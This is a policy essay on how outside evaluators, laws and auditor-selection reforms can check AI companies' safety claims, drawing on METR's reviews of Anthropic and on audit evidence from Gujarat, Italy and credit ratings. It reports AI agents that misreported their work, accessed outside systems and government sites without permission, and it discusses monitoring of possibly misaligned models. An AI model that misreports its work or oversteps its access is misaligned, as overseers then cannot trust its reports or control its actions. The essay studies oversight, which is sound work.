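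It is also unclear how far OpenAI acted against its own interest. An agent that misreports its work and acts without permission is a poor product, and customers would soon have noticed. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that waiting did OpenAI limited commercial harm, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. The company was also under pressure. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it announced the cancellation a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company would show more independence from its commercial interests if it withheld a model that its customers liked and that mainly endangered other people.

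OpenAI did face a decision more like that with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026 with stronger safeguards, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, confirmed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks and could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI both designed the safeguards and judged them adequate, which they may have been. Reporting a dangerous ability also partly serves a company's interest, since it shows customers how powerful the model is.

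Two companies can also reach opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic said its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their models and safeguards differed, so both decisions could have been right, but investors and the public had little information beyond what each company said about itself.

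## How AI companies arrange internal and outside review

The public can learn more about a company's safety decisions if somebody else has seen the evidence behind them. AI companies have shown such evidence to several kinds of reviewer, who differ mainly in how much the company controls:

| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who controls what the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The company | The company | The company |
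| Internal safety team or board committee | The company's executives or board | The company | The company |
| Contracted tester | The company | The company | Usually the company, under the contract |
| Non-profit evaluator | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | Mostly donors | The evaluator, but the company can usually remove confidential material |
| Government institute | The government, usually with the company's consent | Taxpayers | The institute, within the terms it agreed with the company |
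| Auditor with inside access | The company | The company or donors | The auditor, but the company can usually remove confidential material |

In all six arrangements, the company normally decides how much access to give and whether to release the model, whatever the reviewer finds. The table shows the usual pattern, and individual cases vary. Brundage and colleagues point out that when companies share non-public material with outsiders, they typically do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

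### Reviewers on the payroll

The product team tests a model throughout its development and has the most to gain from a launch. Large developers therefore have a safety team with its own managers. Such a team can influence a release, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, but executives set its budget and can overrule it. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Board members face less pressure from launch deadlines than staff do, but they rely on staff for most of what they know about a model.

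Anthropic has had some employees review a safety report written by others. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against the company's intentions. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report, and Anthropic published their review alongside one by METR, a non-profit evaluation group.

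Employees who check their colleagues' work aren't necessarily lenient. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). But the company under review still pays internal reviewers' salaries. Sam McCandlish, the executive responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, is also one of its founders, so he presumably stands to gain a great deal if investors think well of the company.

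Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. The trust may also ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk report, but it had not done so for the August 2026 edition, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the report's main risk assessment. Claude may catch mistakes that human readers miss. However, the assessment is about Claude models and was written by the company that trained Claude, and language models tend to rate their own work too highly.

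### Contractors, non-profits and governments

Outside testers bring skills a company lacks, but they can introduce mistakes. An outside partner built the cybersecurity tests in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

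In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants outside reviewers who have expertise in testing advanced models, own no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. It names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture's inclusion is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of independence, because the firm had announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers.

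METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relies on donors instead, and told them in late 2025 that it could use about $5 million in the following year for each of its three main lines of work (METR, 2025).

Donations remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on AI companies for access to their leading models. Without that access, it can't do the work its donors are paying for. A credit rating agency that doesn't want to lose a regular client faces similar pressure, though it risks losing fees rather than access. The pressure on METR could be weaker, because a company that cut off a respected evaluator would have to explain why.

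A government institute has a secure budget, and it can publish findings that embarrass a company, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its report on Claude Mythos. But the institute has no legal right to test unreleased models and needs their developers' agreement. Governments also have a stake of their own, because they want AI companies to invest in their countries.

### Four levels of assurance

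An outside reviewer's verdict is worth more if the reviewer could have discovered that the company was wrong. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
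- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to do either.

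Auditors might need to examine the internal workings of models, training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of safety decisions, and to interview staff. They would choose their own measures of success, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would also list their assumptions, and the audit would lapse when one stopped being true, because a change to the model can make a finding out of date within days.

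To protect against companies that look for a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait for a period before moving to or from a job at an AI company. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to the auditee-pays model, in which the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, and discuss the model's risks in an appendix. Nobody has tested these protections on AI companies, so the case for them comes from other industries.

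### METR's October review of Anthropic

The most informative outside review of a company's safety argument so far is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended.

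Anthropic argued that its models probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed, that they were very unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in most situations, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a model that tried to cause a catastrophe. If one of these claims proved wrong, the others, if sound, would still support its case.

The METR reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They therefore endorsed the report much less strongly than their agreement on "low" suggests. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities no longer holds once the models improve, and Anthropic is trying to improve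 them as fast as it can.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true.

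Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal report. METR had used more evidence in some earlier reviews. In its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) combined non-public evidence with its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete. For its first review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic for additional evidence in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents several times.

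Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. The veto is still a reason for caution, even though it went unused, because the public might never have heard of a review that Anthropic blocked.

Reviewers can also get a company to fix its argument. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating AI research, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review to account for them. METR published both reviews and listed the differences, so readers can see the company's original argument. But a reviewer who helps repair an argument may find it harder to criticise the next version.

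### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal records and held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

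Here is how the terms compared with those of two other METR projects from 2026:

| Project | What METR could use | The company's rights | How the company used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (May) | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | To approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed | No important redactions, except where METR noted them |
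| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (October) | The internal version of the report | To veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Speed of Anthropic's research (November) | Internal records, scores for unreleased models and interviews | To redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The May project, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), shows that four competing companies can accept an outside evaluator at the same time. According to METR (2026), each company received a private report on its own models, and none had editorial control over the public report.

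The redactions in November mattered because the public evidence was inconclusive. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but equally reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is too wide to support METR's estimate on its own, so the estimate depends partly on evidence that readers can't see. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous.

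METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows readers where Anthropic made redactions. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster. That could well be true, but readers can't check it, and the redactions would also hide anything embarrassing.

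METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote internally. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement sounded more certain than Anthropic was, though it wasn't false.

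In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An outside review can also improve a company's internal checks before the reviewers have read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had accessed outside systems without permission. In August, while gathering material for METR, it noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might not have looked at the missed transcripts again without METR's involvement, although METR's involvement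 didn't require Anthropic to find them.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company should host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models during training. Anthropic said it would do this immediately, whatever other companies did. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the same access as the company's risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. METR's November report made the limits of that promise clearer, because Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could show, even though METR reached its own conclusions.

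The main argument for embedding outside evaluators is that, until recently, they often arrived too late, testing only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before the public does. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but its point about timing seems right.

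Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

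The last objection is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company hosting evaluators, can't make its supervisors leave. Even inspectors with legal powers can become too sympathetic to a company after long contact with it. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

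Critics also object to evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety research. One concern is that evaluators who share the movement's fear of advanced AI may overstate the danger. Another is that evaluators with friends at a company many in the movement admire may trust its assurances too readily. An evaluator could have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

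METR has publicly called Anthropic's case inadequate and Anthropic's monitoring weaker than it looked, so its record doesn't fit a simple account of capture by the company. But in both of its reviews of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A more serious test will come when an embedded evaluator thinks the risk is high and the company wants to go ahead.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one, then publish the result. This would make it harder for evaluators to drift into general advice. The developer would still choose the claims unless the evaluator could add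 some.

### The White House accord and common standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the signatories called the accord "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation.

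A company that breaks a morally binding promise faces only criticism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A promise to partner with an auditor also doesn't settle who chooses the auditor or what it may publish, and existing arrangements are weakest on these points.

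Companies can also change their own commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the latest version of its safety policy had dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show the risks were under control. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a company can't foresee what its policy will need to say in two years, but an evaluator who checks a company against its own policy can't do much if the company can rewrite it.

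In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on shared safety standards that limit how fast they advance. An industry body could write such standards quickly and would understand the technology. But the developers would then jointly decide what counts as passing, and they share an interest in rules that none of them would fail.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The government would have the final say over the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board's independence will depend on who appoints its members and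 whether it can compel companies to provide evidence.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most demanding rules in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but lets the developers do the testing themselves. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any.

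Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission uses these powers, the company no longer has sole control over access and release.

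California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, state to what extent outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. A company could lawfully report that none were involved. The requirement might still encourage outside reviews, because a company that reports none looks bad beside competitors that used them. But Reuel and colleagues found that companies often publish very little when disclosure is voluntary.

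Congress has not passed a law on the subject. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would address Gyges's objection about revocable access, but not the worry that inspectors come to sympathise with the people they work beside.

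In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework that would have required large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, The Decoder reported. If the developer pays the evaluator directly, however, the fee is itself a financial tie. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the framework included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Assignment would take the choice away from the developer, as in the Gujarat experiment with environmental auditors.

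### The case against compulsory outside audits

A law can require audits before enough people are trained to do them. Few people outside the companies know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked at one of the companies or have friends there. If every large developer had to hire an auditor next year, they would compete for the same small groups, and less qualified firms would fill the gap. Strict rules about personal ties would make the shortage worse. The EU code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is a sensible response to this shortage, but it also gives companies a reason not to search very hard.

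Audits could also leak secrets. An auditor who sees training methods at several companies could pass them on by accident, and a thief might find them easier to steal from the auditor than from the developer. If Anthropic is right that the material it redacted in November could help its competitors, publishing it would speed up the race that evaluators are worried about. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. They would also let auditors publish a redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. That seems better than the arrangement in November, because somebody with power over the company could judge whether the redactions were justified.

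A bad audit may be worse than none if people relax because of it. A company could accurately advertise that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, while omitting METR's reasons for agreeing and its view that the report was inadequate. A legal requirement for audits would make this more tempting, because many companies would want only the certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

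Outside review can also take months. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November, by which time METR had studied scores for newer, unreleased models. A law that made companies wait for a review like that before each release could use up a large part of a model's useful life. If the law let a company release the model first, the audit would describe a model the company had partly replaced. Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait because they would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived.

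Rivals suspect that large companies want audits because small ones couldn't afford them. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its own dominance. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. California, for example, applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a threshold would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, though training one still usually takes more money than a small company has.

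## Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that reports bad news. Governments have rarely taken that power away, so researchers have had few chances to measure the effect. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits, which Duflo and colleagues ran in 2009 and 2010 with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

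### False reports despite the rules

A 1996 court ruling required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year to measure pollution in the air and wastewater.

The system already had several safeguards of the kind people now propose for AI audits. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and could close a plant that broke the rules.

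These safeguards didn't stop auditors from making up readings. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while the visits and laboratory tests would have cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often didn't take all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but engineers who measured again found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, where a reading keeps a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously clean, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

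### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to do backchecks (unannounced repeat measurements) on a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
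- In the second year, they tied the fee to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also did backchecks at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The estimates for all pollutants together imply these results:

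| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It worked better for air pollution, where the difference disappeared, than for water pollution, where about 11 points remained.

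Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them. Because this compares the same firms under both systems, the difference can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new one. The researchers also compared these firms' readings directly with backchecks, which they had for far fewer plants. In that comparison, the new system removed about half of the firms' understatement, but the result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12).

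### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Much of this gap comes from a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and the readings are probably genuine.

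J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports that air and water pollution fell by 28%. But in the published results, most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

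A parallel trial tested whether more government inspections would also reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the project's funder, gives preliminary results. Doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, close to the capped figure for the audit reform, so the two trials don't clearly show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

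### Which change mattered

The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change alone, and some of the changes would probably have failed without the others. A higher fee does little if nobody checks the work, since an auditor can keep the money and still invent the readings. Backchecks are less effective if plants can still choose their auditors, because auditors can still win business by being lenient.

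Accuracy pay began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. After falling steadily during the first year, pollution readings in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when accuracy pay began. Auditors probably reported more truthfully once their pay depended on accuracy. But the researchers also drew new auditors at the start of the second year and showed them how the accuracy score worked, so the change in pay may not explain the whole jump.

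Backchecks may also have improved reporting on their own. When the engineers began checking plants in the old system, auditors whose client had just been checked reported more accurately at their other plants in that system. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

### What India kept

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, after the state's High Court approved them. It had also agreed to have outside experts recheck auditors' work, but the rechecks had not started by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead. 3ie, which funded the trial, suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain the delay. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but didn't adopt them.

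Nobody appears to have repeated the trial or measured whether the reduced version keeps auditors honest. That version omits backchecks, which would have made this easy to measure by providing true readings to compare with the auditors' reports.

India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in 2025. The rules provide for random selection of auditors and bar those with personal or financial links to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But companies can also hire their own auditors to check their compliance, and the rules don't address conflicts of interest from payment, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

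### Italian towns that lost their choice of auditor

Italy changed who chose the auditor but not the rules on pay, which helps to separate the effects of two parts of the Gujarat reform. Every Italian town must have its budget audited. Until 2012, the mayor in effect picked the auditor and could reappoint the same person for a second three-year term. A reform replaced this with a random draw from a list of qualified accountants.

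Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, on a date unrelated to the reform. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could therefore compare towns that switched early with similar towns that had not yet switched. The draw removed many of the auditors' local ties. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both figures were 1% or less.

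Towns with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt, and their budget surpluses rose by 8%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it. The gains were larger where the old auditor was in a first term and so was still hoping to be reappointed.

These results suggest that taking away the choice of auditor can help even without paying auditors for accuracy or adding backchecks. However, a national court already reviewed the auditors' reports, and the reform also brought in thousands of new auditors, who account for much of the effect in small towns. The study also measures towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, and a town might collect more tax because an auditor with no ties to it gave it good advice.

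Random assignment can also pass over the best-informed auditor, who may be someone the client already knows. Vannutelli finds that the reform worked better where the new auditor had more expertise. The reform was partly reversed in 2019, when large towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Rotation and appointment by regulators

A milder remedy is rotation, which makes a client change auditors after a fixed number of years. This limits how long an auditor can depend on one client, but the client can still look for a lenient successor. Gujarat had a three-year limit, and false reports were common under it. When Taiwan made companies rotate the partner in charge of their audits, researchers found no improvement in audit quality. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission backed compulsory rotation after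 the Enron scandal, but Congress didn't adopt it.

South Korea has gone further by letting a regulator appoint some companies' auditors. Researchers there often judge an audit by discretionary accruals, the part of a company's profit that depends on its managers' accounting choices. Large discretionary accruals can be a sign that managers are flattering the results. The studies disagree:

- *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009) found lower discretionary accruals at companies with appointed auditors than at companies that chose their own.
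- Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the same companies in periods with and without an appointed auditor and found no improvement on four measures, including accruals and hours worked.
- Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, studied a system introduced in 2019. Companies choose their auditors for six years, and the regulator then appoints one for three. They found that it was associated with better reporting.

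The older system is hard to evaluate because the companies the regulator picked may have differed from the rest. Under the 2019 system, the regulator chooses companies' auditors on a timetable, but people disagree about why this seems to help. According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, discretionary accruals had already fallen from 0.016 to zero in the year before the regulator's chosen auditor took over. Companies therefore argue that the benefit comes from replacing the auditor, not from letting the regulator choose the new one.

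Companies have an interest in that conclusion, because appointed auditors tend to charge more. The timing also fits another explanation, which is that the new auditor acts as a check on the old one. An auditor who knows that a stranger will soon review the same accounts has a reason to correct them first, and that reason is weaker if the client picks the new auditor.

### Who pays for a credit rating

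Bond ratings offer a test of changing only who pays the rater, because the big American agencies once charged investors and later began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap closed. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a larger fee or the issuer's credit was weak.

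Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent study in which Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches by Moody's and S&P and found that the agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. Perhaps issuers shared more information with an agency they had hired, or the earlier ratings had been too harsh. Payment by issuers can therefore create a conflict of interest that pushes ratings upwards while also making them better informed. This trade-off seems to have been much worse by the time of the 2008 financial crisis. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that both agencies later settled with the American government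 over inflated ratings of securities backed by home loans.

### Two teams in one agency

A company that won't give up control of its audits can still separate the people who judge from the people who deal with clients. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* studied a leading rating agency that divided its work between two teams. A CDO (collateralised debt obligation) is a pool of debts sold to investors in slices, and the safest slices lose money only if many of the debts default together. The agency's ratings team dealt with the banks and set the first rating. A surveillance team then monitored the CDO, using the same mathematical model but its own inputs.

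Griffin and Tang compared the ratings and surveillance teams' inputs for 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007 whose surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating. The surveillance team was usually more pessimistic. On average, it assumed a 15% higher correlation between defaults, by the agency's measure. It rated the debts' quality at least one grade lower in 37% of cases and at least one grade higher in 10%. The differences also appeared before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007, and in pools that were almost complete when the ratings team judged them.

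The surveillance team's view of correlation helped to predict which top-rated slices the agency would later downgrade. The odds of a larger downgrade were 2.05 times as high for each unit by which the surveillance team's correlation measure exceeded the ratings team's. The average difference was only 0.116 units, which corresponds to about 9% higher odds. The teams' disagreement over the quality of the debts did not predict downgrades, so the surveillance team was better at judging correlation but not clearly better at judging debt quality.

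The agency doesn't seem to have acted on what its surveillance team found. By the team's figures, about 20% of the CDOs had at least one slice that no longer met the agency's test for the top rating. The team's independence improved its estimates, but investors gained little because the business side's rating remained in place. An AI company's internal safety team could end up in the same position if it judges a model accurately but has no power over the release.

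### From factories to AI

Gujarat's engineers could check an auditor's work with standard equipment and compare the result with a fixed legal limit. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. Someone with a hospital's records can recalculate the accuracy of a sepsis model if there is an agreed definition of sepsis. An outsider can repeat a test of how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests if the developer keeps the tested version available. A regulator could have a second team repeat a random sample of such tests and pay evaluators partly for accuracy.

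There is no agreed way to measure whether a model poses a low risk of catastrophe. When METR and Anthropic gave different reasons for judging the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, no third measurement could settle which of them was right. If a regulator paid evaluators for matching a second opinion, an evaluator who suspected a danger that most others had missed would lose money by reporting it.

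Backchecks could still cover the repeatable parts of a safety review. A second team could verify that the evaluator ran the tests it described, read the transcripts it cited and reported the failures it found. This would deter invented or careless work but not a generous interpretation of real evidence.

Copying the Gujarat reforms may not bring an 80% improvement in AI evaluation, because many of the auditors there were fabricating numbers and could stop as soon as honesty paid better. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators fabricate results. They are more likely to have the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in their experiments, which fines or bonuses may not reduce. Taking away the developer's choice of evaluator looks more promising for this bias, because it weakens the relationship that produces it. Italy's auditors also had to use considerable judgment, and Vannutelli points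 out that their work is harder to backcheck than a pollution reading.

Random assignment needs a fairly large pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and Italy has more than 150,000 registered accountants. Only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and they have different specialties, so a random draw could send a biosecurity group to assess a model's hacking skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For AI, a public body could assign an evaluator to each developer for two or three years and pay it from a levy on all developers.

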